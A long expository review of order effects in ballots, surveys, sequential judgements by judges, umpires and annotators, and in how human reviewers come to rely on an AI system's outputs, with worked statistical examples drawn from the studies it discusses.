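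In the 462 elections with six candidates for three seats, each position would have produced 231 winners if order had no effect. The first produced 284, the second only 218 and the last 239. Satisficing could still play a part, especially if some voters do not realise that they have several votes, but a simple version of it is incomplete. Something else must make the first name attractive. Voters may find more reasons to choose it, as Miller and Krosnick think, or may simply notice it most easily.

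Voters answer yes or no to each ballot measure separately, so a yes on the first does not use up a vote that could have gone to the second. Satisficing therefore gives no reason to expect measures at the top to do better. Texas has ordered its measures by lot since 1986, and among the 240 that reached voters up to 2015, the correlation between position and approval was −0.01.

In California, by contrast, approval falls by about half a percentage point with each step down the ballot. But this may reflect the type of proposal, because the state long listed proposals from the legislature before those from citizens, and between 1958 and 2014 voters approved 72% of the legislature's proposals and only 37% of the citizens'. When researchers compared 242 Californian results with pre-election polls, they found no reliable effect of position. A long ballot may still tire voters. In San Diego County,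 support for a proposal fell by 0.12 percentage points for every extra contest listed before it.

Voters who rank candidates have to think about more than one name. *Analyzing Ballot Order Effects When Voters Rank Candidates* examines surveys and elections from 2022 and finds that these voters seem less sensitive to particular positions. Some of them follow a pattern, such as numbering the candidates straight down the page. Randomising the order of names spreads the benefit of such patterns among the candidates, but the rankings still contain choices that don't reflect voters' preferences.

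### Rules and court cases

American states use different methods to decide whose name comes first on the ballot. Ballotpedia's *Rules on ballot order and party labeling* counted these methods in August 2025. Thirteen states drew lots, eight ordered candidates by party, eight listed them alphabetically and only four rotated names between precincts. Massachusetts put incumbents first, Illinois used the order in which candidates filed their papers, and the other fifteen combined methods.

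Rotating names gives fairer results than drawing lots. KGOU's *Oklahoma election officials conduct drawing for party, candidate order on upcoming ballot* (2026) describes how Oklahoma drew the parties' names from a box in July 2026. Every party had the same chance, but the Republicans won the draw and will be listed first in all partisan elections for two years. Rotation would divide any advantage of being listed first among the parties in every election. Its main drawback is that officials have to print several versions of the ballot and cannot send every voter the same sample.

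Courts have also disagreed. In 1975, California's Supreme Court struck down a rule that put incumbents first, and in 1996 a federal judge rejected Oklahoma's rule that always put Democrats first. Florida still gives first place to the party that won the last election for governor. A judge ruled against this, but an appeals court threw out the decision in 2020. According to WLRN, the appeals court held that the plaintiffs had no standing to sue, had sued the wrong official and had raised a political question, so its decision did not depend on whether the order effect is real.

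In West Virginia, the party whose presidential candidate last won the state appears first on the ballot. In *Dakota Nelson v. Mac Warner*, a different appeals court upheld that rule because it judged that the state's interest in efficient voting and less confusion justified the burden on the plaintiffs. New Jersey's dispute was about whole sections of the ballot, where counties had given some primary candidates a better place than others. Winger (2026) reports in *Last Remaining New Jersey County Agrees to Settle 2024 Lawsuit Over Primary* that the last county agreed in August 2026 never to use the old format again.

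### When one question affects the next

An earlier question in a survey can also change what a later one brings to mind. In the poll about Clinton and Gore, each man's rating moved towards the other's when the question about him came second. David Moore of Gallup published these results in 2002 and found different patterns in other pairs of questions.

When pollsters asked whether the Republican politicians Newt Gingrich and Bob Dole were honest, Gingrich's rating fell from 41% when he came first to 33% when he came second, while Dole's rose from 60% to 64%. When they asked about admitting two banned baseball players to the Hall of Fame, both players had less support when they came second. Support fell from 64% to 52% for Pete Rose and from 45% to 33% for Shoeless Joe Jackson.

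The psychologists Zheng Wang and Jerome Busemeyer noticed that one quantity should stay the same in many such cases, however much the individual ratings change. They derived it from quantum probability, the mathematics that physicists use when one measurement affects the next. (The theory borrows only the mathematics and does not claim that quantum physics takes place in the brain.) For two yes-or-no questions A and B, the prediction is:

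P(yes to both, A first) + P(no to both, A first) = P(yes to both, B first) + P(no to both, B first)

The share of people who give the same answer to both questions does not depend on the order of the questions. In the Clinton and Gore poll, this share was 77.9% with Clinton first and 77.5% with Gore first.

The theory represents a person's opinion as an arrow and each possible answer as a direction. The closer the arrow is to an answer's direction, the more likely the person is to give that answer. Giving it turns the arrow to that direction, so the person answers the second question with a changed opinion. In the simplest version, yes and no are at right angles, and an angle *θ* separates yes to A from yes to B. The chance that the second answer matches the first is then cos² *θ*, whichever question comes first. An angle of about 28 degrees gives the 78% in the poll.

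More complex versions, in which each answer covers a plane or a larger space, make the same prediction. Let A and B stand for the operations that project the arrow onto yes for each question. The share of matching answers then depends on this expression:

1 − A − B + AB + BA

Order matters because AB and BA are different operations. But exchanging A and B doesn't change the expression for the share of matching answers, so that share is the same in either order.

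In 2014, Wang, Busemeyer and two colleagues tested the equality on 70 national surveys of 651 to 3,006 people each and found strong support for it. This is impressive because the prediction has no adjustable numbers, though pairs of questions that show no order effect are weaker evidence because they satisfy the equality automatically. The baseball question violated the equality. Wang and Busemeyer point out that interviewers had given people information about each player before asking about him, so that information, as well as the first question, could have changed their opinions.

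### Does the equality need quantum theory?

The simplest quantum model also predicts that people who have just said yes to Clinton are as likely to say yes to Gore as people who have just said yes to Gore are to say yes to Clinton. In the poll, these figures were 92% and 74%, so the prediction failed. Thomas Boyer-Kassem and two colleagues tested predictions of this kind in 2016 and found that the simplest models failed on most of the data sets they examined. The more complex versions avoid this problem, but they have more adjustable parameters and so are harder to test.

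In 2014, Busemeyer himself, with Andrei Khrennikov and two other colleagues, identified a further problem with the standard quantum model, which has difficulty producing both order effects and consistent answers to a repeated question. If a pollster asks about Clinton, then Gore, then Clinton again, most people would presumably repeat their first answer about Clinton. But in the model, if the question about Gore can change people's opinion of Clinton, some of them should answer differently the second time.

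An ordinary explanation can also account for the equality. Suppose that some people privately trust only one of the two men, and that a third of them make their second answer match their first to seem consistent. Everyone else says what they think. The people who match their answers do so in either order, so the total share of matching answers stays the same, but the order determines which answer they repeat. Someone in this group who trusts only Gore says no twice if asked about Clinton first and yes twice if asked about Gore first.

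Suppose 48% of people trust both men, 5% only Clinton, 28% only Gore and 19% neither. The table compares this rule's results with the poll's. It includes only people who answered both questions, so the totals differ slightly from those in the first section.

| Whom people said they trusted | Poll, Clinton first | Rule, Clinton first | Poll, Gore first | Rule, Gore first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 49% | 50% | 56% | 57% |
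| Only Clinton | 4% | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| Only Gore | 18% | 19% | 20% | 19% |
| Neither | 29% | 28% | 21% | 21% |

The starting figures were chosen to fit the poll results, but the rule comes within about two points of every result. It also explains most of Gore's fall, which was larger than Moreira and de Barros's Bayesian formula could produce. The rule raises Clinton and lowers Gore by about 8 points each when the question about him comes second. In the poll, before rounding, Clinton rose by 5.3 points and Gore fell by 9.5.

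This rule can't explain Gingrich and Dole, whose ratings moved apart, so people must sometimes do something other than repeat themselves. But David Kellen and two colleagues showed in 2018 that several models based on ordinary probability can satisfy the equality. The equality therefore seems to be a real regularity in survey answers, but it is not good evidence that people's opinions follow quantum rules.

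## Judging many cases one after another

As with survey questions, when people judge loan applications or exam papers one after another, earlier cases can affect how they judge later ones, even if the cases are unrelated.

Suppose the reviewer's ten summaries come from ten rival systems and she has to pass or fail each one. A mediocre summary may look worse than it is if she reads it straight after an excellent one, an effect called sequential contrast. Or she may start from the high mark she has just given and adjust down too little, so the mediocre summary's mark is too high. Psychologists call this assimilation, and it is a form of anchoring. If she has just passed three summaries in a row, she may feel that a failure is due. This is the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a run of equal outcomes must soon end even when each outcome is independent of the others. When she judges the second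 summary, she does not yet know how good or bad they can be, so she may give it a cautious mark near the middle.

| Cause | Effect of a good case on the next verdict | When it should be strongest |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential contrast | Lowers it | The two cases differ greatly in quality |
| Assimilation | Raises it | The two cases seem alike |
| Gambler's fallacy | Lowers it, if the good case passed | After a long run of passes |
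| Unsettled standard | Depends on the range of cases so far | Early in the session |

Contrast and the gambler's fallacy are easy to confuse because both push a verdict away from the previous one. Researchers can separate them by comparing cases that follow a narrow pass with cases that follow an outstanding one. Contrast predicts harsher judgement after the outstanding case, while the gambler's fallacy predicts no difference, since the previous verdict was a pass both times.

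### Asylum judges, loan officers and umpires

In 2016 the economists Daniel Chen, Tobias Moskowitz and Kelly Shue looked for the gambler's fallacy in three kinds of professional decision. American asylum judges were up to 3.3 percentage points more likely to reject an applicant if they had approved the previous one. For a judge who approves half of all applicants, that would mean approving about 48% after an approval and 52% after a rejection. Among loan officers in an experiment in India, the difference was up to 8 points. Baseball umpires were less likely to call a strike if their last call had been a strike, especially on pitches near the edge of the strike zone.

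The umpires provide the clearest evidence of error, because cameras record where each pitch went. Nobody can check asylum decisions this way, so the asylum result depends on the assumption that strong and weak cases reach a judge in no particular order. The effect was larger after two identical decisions in a row, as the gambler's fallacy predicts, and smaller among experienced decision-makers. Chen, Moskowitz and Shue thought the fallacy was the best explanation but could not completely rule out contrast effects.

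### The parole study and its critics

A much more famous result concerns when in the working day a judge hears a case. In 2011 Shai Danziger and two colleagues analysed 1,112 rulings by eight Israeli judges, mostly on requests for parole. Two meal breaks divided each day into three sessions. The share of favourable rulings fell from about 65% at the start of a session to nearly zero at the end, then returned to about 65% after the break. Danziger and his colleagues suggested that making one decision after another tires judges, who then choose the easier option of refusing.

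Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard replied the same year that the cases were not in random order. The parole board tried to finish all the cases from one prison before a break, and prisoners without a lawyer usually came last. Those prisoners were much less likely to get parole, so the parole rate would fall during a session even if the judges never tired. Danziger and his colleagues answered that the pattern remained when they controlled for legal representation.

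Andreas Glöckner pointed out another problem in 2016. Favourable rulings took about seven minutes and refusals about five, so a judge who can estimate a case's length may avoid starting a long one just before a break. Suppose a session lasts 12 minutes, a favourable ruling takes 8 minutes, a refusal takes 4, and half the prisoners deserve a favourable ruling. The judge stops for the break as soon as the next case would not fit. The first ruling is then favourable 50% of the time. The second is favourable in only 33% of the sessions that have one, because two favourable rulings do not fit in one session. A third case fits only if all three are refusals, so the third ruling is never favourable.

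In this example, the rate falls from 50% to zero even though the judge decides every case correctly. Glöckner concluded from simulations that the original study had overestimated the effect. Judges may still become harsher as they tire, but the drop from 65% to nearly zero can't be used to measure how much harsher.

### When the judge does not yet know the range

Performing late in a contest seems to be an advantage. Wändi Bruine de Bruin reported in 2005 that later contestants got better marks in both the Eurovision Song Contest and international figure skating. The effect in the song contest was similar whether judges scored after each performance or at the end, and the skating judges scored after each performance, so the advantage did not depend on having to remember every performance. *Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation* (Wang and Pananjady, 2022) cites a figure of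 2 percentile points for each place later that a skater performs. At that rate, a skater who performed ten places later in a field of 20 would rank about four places higher.

A skater's performance has no known correct mark, so Wang and Pananjady asked online workers to judge circles, whose sizes can be measured. The workers saw the circles one at a time and judged which tenth of the whole set each one fell into by size. They did not know the sizes of later circles and could not change earlier answers. In the first experiment, 240 people judged five circles, two people for each of the 120 possible orders. The two smallest circles got lower scores the later they appeared, while the largest got slightly higher ones. People apparently avoided extreme scores at first because a smaller or larger circle might follow.

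This effect helps a good contestant who goes late and hurts a bad one, so it cannot explain why marks would rise for contestants in general. Bruine de Bruin and Gideon Keren had suggested in 2003 that marks could rise because people comparing a new option with earlier ones concentrate on the features that only the new one has. If those features are mostly attractive, later options benefit.

In another experiment, two groups of 25 people rated ten circles on a scale from 1 to 10. The last five circles were the same large ones for both groups. People who had first seen five small circles gave the large ones an average of 8.99, while people who had first seen the same five large circles gave them 6.78. The groups should have differed because people had to rate each circle relative to their own set, so the difference alone does not show a contrast effect. The correct averages were 8 and 5.5.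 Both groups scored about a point too high, and the gap between them was close to the correct one. The same shift would be an error for a reviewer who has to apply a fixed standard.

A third experiment produced clear errors. Fifty people saw the smallest of five circles first, then the three largest, and finally the second smallest. Only 10 of them gave the last circle a higher score than the first, although it was larger. Poor memory was not the only reason, because 16 of the 25 people who correctly remembered afterwards that the last circle was larger had scored the two the wrong way round. When another 50 people saw the same sequence with the first and last circles swapped, 49 scored the two in the right order.

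Wang and Pananjady explain this with a simple rule for the score of each item:

score = *r* / (*t* + 1)

Here *t* is the item's place in the queue and *r* is its rank among the items so far, with 1 for the worst. The first item always gets 1/2, since there is nothing to compare it with. The second gets 1/3 if it is worse than the first and 2/3 if it is better. In the experiment with the reversed scores, the rule gives 0.50 to the smallest circle, which came first, and 2/6, or 0.33, to the second smallest, which came last. The correct values on this scale are 0.17 and 0.33, so the reversal comes entirely from the error in the first score.

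If all orders are equally likely, this rule gives the smallest expected squared error of any rule open to a judge who has to score each item at once. A judge can therefore do as well as possible on every case and still rank some of them wrongly. Other rules based only on an item's place and its rank so far have the same problem. Suppose the item of middle quality comes third, after the worst and then the best. It should score higher than the first item. If the best comes first and the worst second, it should score lower than the first item. But its place and rank are the same in both orders, and so are the first item's, so neither score can change. With three items, the judge can avoid a reversal only by giving both the same score. Wang and Pananjady prove that with four or more items, some order always produces a reversal. (They also developed a way to correct such scores, which a later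 section describes.)

People who already know the range should have less trouble. Even the workers gave the first circle a score that partly reflected its size, perhaps because they had seen examples in the instructions. Wang and Pananjady mention that full-time markers of essays for the GRE, an American admissions test, read so many that they gradually learn the range. Experienced judges can still misjudge candidates when their quality changes from one year to the next.

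### Judging whether documents are relevant

Researchers who test search engines need people to judge how relevant each document is to a query, and they began studying the effects of order decades ago. In two experiments reported in *Order effects*, Eisenberg and Barry (1988) gave students descriptions of 15 documents, ordered either from most to least relevant or the reverse. Order influenced scores on both a seven-point scale and an open-ended one. Saracevic's (2007) review reports 42 students in one experiment and 32 in the other. Because relevance rose or fell steadily through the list, the experiments could not separate the effect of contrast between documents from that of a standard that had not yet settled.

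Later experiments gave less consistent results. Huang and Wang (2004), in *The influence of document presentation order and number of documents judged*, found order effects in sets of 15 to 60 documents but not in sets of 5 or 75. Xu and Wang (2008) considered the existing evidence inconclusive. In their own study, the effect of position followed a curve in longer lists, which they explained partly by learning and partly by careless reading.

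Better evidence comes from the assessors at TREC, an American programme for testing search engines. Some unknowingly judged the same document twice, because the collections contained copies and near-copies. Scholer, Turpin and Sanderson (2011), in *Quantifying Test Collection Quality Based on the Consistency of Relevance Judgements*, looked at pairs in which the assessor had called at least one copy relevant. The two verdicts differed in 15% to 24% of these pairs, depending on the collection and the scale.

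Assessors were more likely to give two copies of a document different verdicts when the copies were far apart in the queue. In one collection, an average of 133 documents separated copies that got different verdicts, compared with 32 for copies that got the same verdict. The difference was statistically significant in three of the five collections. Assessors were also more consistent when they had seen similar documents in between, especially shortly before the second copy. Both results suggest that the assessors' standard shifted over time or that they partly forgot it.

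The previous verdict also mattered. In the largest collection, assessors judged 20% of all documents relevant, but 42% of those that followed a relevant one. Clustering of relevant documents could explain much of this difference, so Scholer and colleagues checked the copies that had received different verdicts. A change to "relevant" was more common immediately after another relevant document (8.0%, against 3.0% overall), and a change to "not relevant" was more common after an irrelevant one (13.5%, against 10.6%). The assessors therefore showed assimilation, while the asylum judges and umpires showed the opposite tendency. One possible reason is that most documents in such a queue are irrelevant, so a long run of rejections does not seem strange.

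An assessor's score for one document can be pulled toward the score of the document before it, while a slower effect can push scores the other way. *AI Can Be Cognitively Biased* (2024) describes a 2013 study by Scholer and others in which assessors who started with poor documents gave higher scores to later ones. Researchers call this threshold priming, because the early documents set the standard for the rest. The 2024 paper looks for the same effect in language models that judge documents in batches. In *Mitigating the Threshold Priming Effect in Large Language Model-Based Relevance Judgments*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025) try to reduce it by giving the model a personality.

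### People who label data for AI systems

Many AI systems learn from examples that people have labelled, often in long queues of short texts. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017), in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, tested whether these labels depend on the ones before them, using the following model:

current label = *β*₀ + *β*₁ × previous label + *β*₂ × expert's label + random error

If the previous label has no influence, *β*₁ is zero. A positive value means assimilation, while a negative one means contrast or the gambler's fallacy. (For yes-or-no labels, they used a version of the model that predicts the odds of a yes.)

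In two tasks with only two possible answers, *β*₁ was negative. In one, workers judged whether one sentence followed from another, and in the other, which of two events had happened first. Suppose an item has a 50% chance of getting a label when the previous item got the other label. Among the more accurate workers, when the previous item got the same label, that chance fell to about 46% in the sentence task and 36% in the event task. The effect in the event task is much larger than the one Chen, Moskowitz and Shue found among asylum judges. The analysis cannot separate contrast from the gambler's fallacy.

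When workers scored translations on a 100-point scale, *β*₁, the coefficient on the previous score, was positive. Among good workers it was only 0.030, falling from 0.044 in the first third of a batch to 0.015 in the last third. These workers seem to have relied less on the previous score as they got used to the scale. Among workers whose scores failed a quality check, *β*₁ was 0.192 and did not decline over the batch.

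Averaging the workers' scores did not remove the bias, because everyone who worked on a batch saw the same order. Even with 15 workers per sentence, translations that followed a good one scored 0.12 standard deviations higher than those that followed a bad one. The coefficient of 0.030 would imply a gap of only about 0.07, but that coefficient is probably too low. Mathur and colleagues had no expert scores for this task, so they used the workers' own average, which contains the same bias. The gap of 0.12 may be too high, since good translations may have followed other good ones by chance. The effect on the score of a whole translation system is small, because its sentences follow good and bad ones about equally often, but it matters more to anyone who uses the score of a single sentence.

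Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2024), in *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks*, found a gradual drift in another large set of labels. About 900 Americans each read up to 50 tweets and said whether each one contained hate speech or offensive language. They were 2.8 percentage points less likely to call the fiftieth tweet hateful than the first, and 4.5 points less likely to call it offensive. Beck and colleagues think tiredness or boredom may be the cause. As in the translation task, everyone who worked on a batch saw the same order, and only about 60 different tweets appeared at each position. Some of the decline may therefore be due to which tweets happened to be near the end.

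The order of the questions also affected these labels, as it does in opinion polls. Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation Sensitivity*, had collected the data by randomly assigning people to five arrangements. In one, people checked all their tweets for hate speech and then went through them again for offensive language. Another reversed the two rounds. Each label was less common when it came second. People called 59.0% of tweets offensive when that round came first and 54.4% when it came second. The figures for hate speech were 33.5% and 31.8%.

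Kern and colleagues then trained copies of BERT, a language model, on the labels from each arrangement. In two of the arrangements, people answered both questions about one tweet before moving to the next. Models trained on these labels detected hate speech slightly better when the hate speech question came first, with an accuracy of 70.4% compared with 68.1% (averaged over hateful and other tweets). The two sets of models also disagreed about some tweets, although they had learned from the same texts. But models did no better on test labels collected in the same way as their training labels, so they do not seem to have learned a distinct standard from each arrangement.

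Annotators sometimes notice that earlier items influence their ratings. For *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (Gailit, Muischnek and Sirts, 2025), annotators rated 1,000 Estonian texts from 0 (fully objective) to 100 (fully subjective). One said in an interview that after several subjective texts in a row, she might have started looking for signs of objectivity and rated the next text as too objective. This would be a contrast effect, the opposite of what Mathur and colleagues measured among people scoring translations.

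The two annotators' new ratings correlated with their own earlier ones at only 0.58 and 0.42. Each annotator saw the texts in a random order, so part of the change may have come from texts appearing next to different ones. But the texts were also unusually difficult, and the annotators no longer remembered their first scores. Gailit and colleagues did not measure how much of the change came from order.

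## When an AI system's successes or errors come first

Many annotators now check labels that an AI system suggests instead of labelling texts from scratch. Radiologists and content moderators review AI outputs similarly. Reviewers learn how reliable the system is as they work, so a run of good or bad outputs at the start could change how they treat later ones. Researchers have tested this in at least four studies since 2020, with conflicting results.

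### Undercorrection and overcorrection

A reviewer undercorrects when she accepts a wrong output and overcorrects when she rejects or changes a right one. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, measure each mistake as a rate:

undercorrection rate = wrong outputs accepted / all wrong outputs

overcorrection rate = right outputs rejected / all right outputs

These rates can change even when overall accuracy does not. Suppose an AI system produces 800 correct outputs and 200 wrong ones. A trusting reviewer accepts 60 of the wrong outputs and rejects 16 of the correct ones, so her undercorrection rate is 30% and her overcorrection rate is 2%. A suspicious reviewer accepts only 20 wrong outputs but rejects 56 correct ones, so her rates are 10% and 7%. Both make 76 mistakes. If a system's early successes make people more trusting, they should undercorrect more and overcorrect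 less, but their overall accuracy might stay the same.

### Two early experiments

The clearest evidence for a lasting first impression comes from *Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance* (Nourani, Roy and colleagues, 2021). In the study, 110 students used a tool for searching 30 cooking videos to check whether kitchen staff had followed nine rules, such as a limit on how many days a week they could use pineapples. The tool ran on a real AI model that recognised some things well, such as carrots, and others badly, such as pineapples. Four rules depended on the model's strengths, four depended on its weaknesses, and the ninth checked that students were paying attention. About half the students saw the model's strengths first, and the rest saw its weaknesses first.

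Students who saw the model's strengths first gave more wrong answers about the rules, by about half a standard deviation. Afterwards, all the students estimated how accurately the model recognised particular items. Those who had seen its weaknesses first underestimated its accuracy on the items it recognised well and were less sure of their estimates. The two groups did not differ significantly in how they judged its weaknesses.

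Some students also saw explanations of the search results, such as the video segments that the model had used. The explanations made students more confident that they could predict the model's results, but their predictions were right only about 60% of the time, with or without explanations. The explanations also did not significantly change the number of wrong answers or the effect of order.

Nourani and colleagues conclude that a good start made students rely on the system too much. This is plausible, but they inferred reliance from wrong answers and from how much students said they had used the explanations, without counting how often students accepted a wrong search result. Students with a bad start did not spend significantly longer on the task or run more searches, though they may have watched the videos more carefully. Tiredness is another possible cause of the wrong answers, because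 students who began with the model's strengths reached the difficult rules near the end of a task that took about 20 minutes.

A year earlier, *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2020) had found no effect of order on trust. The researchers showed 153 online workers 90 photographs in three rounds and told them that an AI system had drawn a box around every human face. The researchers had actually placed the boxes by hand, with errors in 18 of the photographs. The share of correctly marked photographs rose from 70% to 80% and then 90% for some people, fell from 90% to 70% for others, and stayed at 80% for the rest.

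About half the people corrected the boxes and believed that the system was learning from their corrections. The others only marked each photograph as right or wrong. At the end, everyone rated statements such as "The system performs reliably". These trust ratings did not depend significantly on whether the errors had come early or late, even though people had noticed whether the system was getting better or worse. But the people who corrected the boxes trusted the system less than the others did, and thought it was less accurate. Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that the effort of fixing an error makes the error easier to remember.

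That result now looks weaker. In a follow-up, *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026) combined some of the original data with data from new participants. All 107 people saw a system with constant accuracy. Those who corrected boxes no longer differed significantly from the others in their trust or estimates of the system's accuracy, although the abstract still reports lower trust. They did have a more negative impression of how the system had changed.

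The follow-up also found that people's ratings can drift when nothing about the system changes. People thought the face detector was less accurate in the third round than in the first, although it was right 80% of the time in both. In two further experiments, 144 online workers and 94 students judged a system that sorted extracts from history and computer science textbooks. Both groups thought it was improving when it was not. The researchers had counterbalanced the order of the texts for the students, so an unlucky sequence cannot explain the result. A change in one person's ratings during a session is therefore not enough to show an order effect.

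### Two larger experiments

Beck and colleagues recruited 2,784 Americans to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI system had supposedly taken from company reports. Each person saw ten tables, with one suggested figure for each, and either accepted the suggestion or marked it as wrong. The same three tables always came first, with suggestions that were all correct for half the people and all wrong for the other half. The other seven suggestions, three correct and four wrong, were the same for everyone and came in random order.

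The first three suggestions made no significant difference to accuracy, undercorrection or overcorrection on the last seven. People overcorrected slightly more after three errors, but the difference was small enough to be chance. The experiment could detect a two-point difference in accuracy, so a large effect would probably have been visible. People who had to type in the right figure whenever they marked a suggestion as wrong accepted more wrong suggestions than people who did not have to. But they also rejected fewer right ones, so their accuracy was higher, at 68% compared with 66%. People who disliked AI caught more errors than people who liked it.

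However, the AI was right six times out of ten for one group and three times out of ten for the other, so this is not a pure test of order. After three errors, people had good reason to trust the system less, in addition to any bias a bad start might cause, yet the two groups behaved almost identically.

Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues (2025), in *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction*, again used boxes around faces but made the task harder. They showed 713 people blurred photographs, each with one face and a box that an AI system had supposedly placed. People had six seconds to confirm the box or move it. When the box was wrong, it covered either a quarter of the face or none of it. The researchers chose half the photographs because the face was easy to find and half because it was hard.

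In the first of two experiments, 359 people judged 40 photographs in a single session. The AI was right 60% of the time overall. Its accuracy rose from 40% in the first half to 80% in the second for one group, fell from 80% to 40% for another, and stayed constant for a third. The main measure was agreement, the share of the AI's box that the person's final box covered. Agreement was 1 if the person confirmed the AI's box and 0 if they moved it so far that it no longer overlapped its original position.

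Order affected how much people agreed with the system's wrong boxes on hard photographs. Average agreement was 0.19 among people who saw most of the errors early and 0.24 in both of the other groups. On easy photographs, it was between 0.13 and 0.15 in every group. The people who agreed less with the wrong boxes were not noticeably better at the task overall, since the average accuracy of people's final boxes was 0.75 or 0.76 in every group. The three groups also reported similar trust in the system, with average ratings of 3.06, 3.11 and 3.13 on a seven-point scale.

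In the second experiment, another 354 people completed two sessions of 40 photographs each. In the first session, the system was right 40%, 60% or 80% of the time, depending on the group. The researchers then told everyone that they were updating the model and showed all the groups the same second session, in which it was right 60% of the time. Agreement in that session averaged 0.63, 0.62 and 0.61, and the first session had no significant effect on it. The accuracy of people's corrections to wrong boxes differed by at most two points.

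### What a five-point difference means

The agreement scores, 0.19 after early errors and 0.24 otherwise, measure how far boxes overlap, and a person can score above zero without approving anything. The difference between the scores therefore doesn't show that people would approve 50 more of every 1,000 wrong outputs when the errors don't come early.

Half the wrong boxes on hard photographs already covered a quarter of the face. Someone who moved such a box exactly onto the face would still score 0.25, while someone who did the same with a completely wrong box would score 0. Perfect correction of every wrong box therefore gives an average agreement of 0.125. If *c* is the share of wrong boxes that people confirm, and they correct all the others perfectly, then:

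agreement = *c* + (1 − *c*) × 0.125

On this reading, an agreement of 0.19 means that people confirmed about 7% of the wrong boxes, and 0.24 means about 13%. Out of 1,000 wrong outputs, they would approve 131 instead of 74. The number of approved errors nearly doubles, which sounds much worse than a five-point rise in agreement.

However, people did not correct hard photographs perfectly. Many probably moved the box part of the way or to the wrong place. If people with a good start moved each wrong box slightly less far, that could explain the whole five-point gap without any extra approvals. The figure of about 50 extra errors in 1,000 is therefore a reasonable illustration, but the experiment did not measure it, and it applies only to hard cases. On easy photographs, agreement with wrong boxes was close to the 0.125 that perfect correction would give, so people seem to have approved few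 of them, whatever the order. In a review with equal numbers of easy and hard errors, as in this experiment, the difference would be nearer 25 in 1,000.

People's unnecessary changes to the AI's boxes were a bigger problem than order. When the AI's box on a hard photograph was exactly right, average agreement was only 0.67, because people often moved the box off the face.

### Learning about the system, or an order effect?

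A reviewer who has just seen several errors has good reason to be suspicious of the next output. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram, of which one, three or five failed. People then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves and earn 50 cents if it succeeded. The average bid was 27 cents after one failure, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five.

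The groups saw different numbers of errors, so this is not an order effect. If anything, people reacted too little. A 90% chance of winning 50 cents is worth 45 cents, and a 50% chance is worth 25, so the bids might have differed by 20 cents instead of 6. However, people had to write their own instructions for the tool, so they may not have expected the same success rate they had seen. Some people saw the tasks from easiest to hardest and others the reverse, which changed when the errors came, but Anthis and colleagues do not report whether the order mattered.

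To see what an unbiased person would do in the other experiments, suppose a reviewer starts with no idea how accurate a system is and considers every level of accuracy equally likely. If she can tell afterwards whether each output was right, Bayes' rule gives her this estimate of the chance that the next one will be right:

estimate = (right outputs so far + 1) / (all outputs so far + 2)

The estimate depends only on the totals, and the table shows which experiments gave every group the same ones.

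| Experiment | Same overall AI accuracy for every group? | Difference between the groups |
|---|---|---|
| Nourani and colleagues, 110 people | Same rules, but people chose their own searches | More wrong answers after strengths; strengths underrated after weaknesses |
| Honeycutt and colleagues, 2020, 153 people | Yes, 80% | No significant difference in trust |
| Beck and colleagues, 2,784 people | No, 60% or 30% | No significant difference on the last seven suggestions |
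| Pesenti and colleagues, one session, 359 people | Yes, 60% | Agreement with wrong boxes on hard photographs of 0.19 or 0.24; none in trust |
| Pesenti and colleagues, two sessions, 354 people | No, 40%, 60% or 80% in the first session | No significant difference in later agreement |

Even equal totals are not enough if researchers average people's decisions over the whole session, because the totals match only at the end. After 20 photographs in the one-session experiment, a reviewer who met the errors early would have seen 8 right boxes and would estimate the system's accuracy at 9/22, or 41%. One who met the successes early would have seen 16 and would estimate 17/22, or 77%. After all 40, both would estimate 60%.

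The two reviewers would also see the 16 wrong boxes at different times. With early errors, 12 of them appear in the first half, while the reviewer's estimate is falling towards 41%. With early successes, 12 appear in the second half, while the estimate is falling from 77% to 60%. If the errors are spread evenly within each half, the average estimate when a wrong box appears is 45% with early errors, 58% with constant accuracy and 68% with early successes.

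A person who cannot tell whether the box on a hard photograph is right has to rely partly on the system's record. She should therefore agree less with wrong boxes when errors come early, even if she has no bias. Pesenti and colleagues interpret the gap between 0.19 and 0.24 as a small primacy effect, but reasonable learning during the session could produce a gap in the same direction. The experiment cannot separate the two explanations. To do so, researchers would have to give people the same outputs in different orders and compare how they treat an identical final set.

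The ratings people gave at the end are a fairer test, because by then the groups had seen equally accurate systems. Those ratings did not differ significantly between groups in the one-session experiment or in Honeycutt's 2020 experiment. Nourani's groups of students did judge the model's strengths differently, but the students had chosen their own searches, so the groups may not have seen the same evidence.

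### Why the results may differ

One likely reason is that people can check some outputs for themselves. After three right suggestions, the formula above gives the next one an 80% chance of being right, or odds of 4 to 1. After three wrong ones, it gives a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4. The reviewer then looks at the table and multiplies these odds by the likelihood ratio of what she finds.

Suppose she notices that the suggested figure has two digits swapped, which is 100 times as likely if the suggestion is wrong as if it is right. The odds that it is right fall to 1 to 25 after a good start and 1 to 400 after a bad one, so she should reject it in both cases. If she has only a vague doubt, which is twice as likely if the suggestion is wrong, the odds become 2 to 1 after a good start and 1 to 8 after a bad one, so the first three suggestions decide whether she accepts it. A system's record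 should matter most when the reviewer cannot tell from the suggestion itself whether it is right.

Much of the evidence fits this. The faces in Honeycutt's photographs were easy to see, and order had no detectable effect on trust. In the one-session experiment with blurred photographs, order affected agreement only on the hard ones. Beck's participants caught 82% of spelling errors such as swapped digits and about 77% of figures from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that depended on the definitions in the instructions. The first three suggestions may have influenced people on those difficult errors without changing the average much. If one wrong suggestion in four contained one of these difficult errors, a 10-point effect on those alone would raise the overall undercorrection rate by only 2.5 points.

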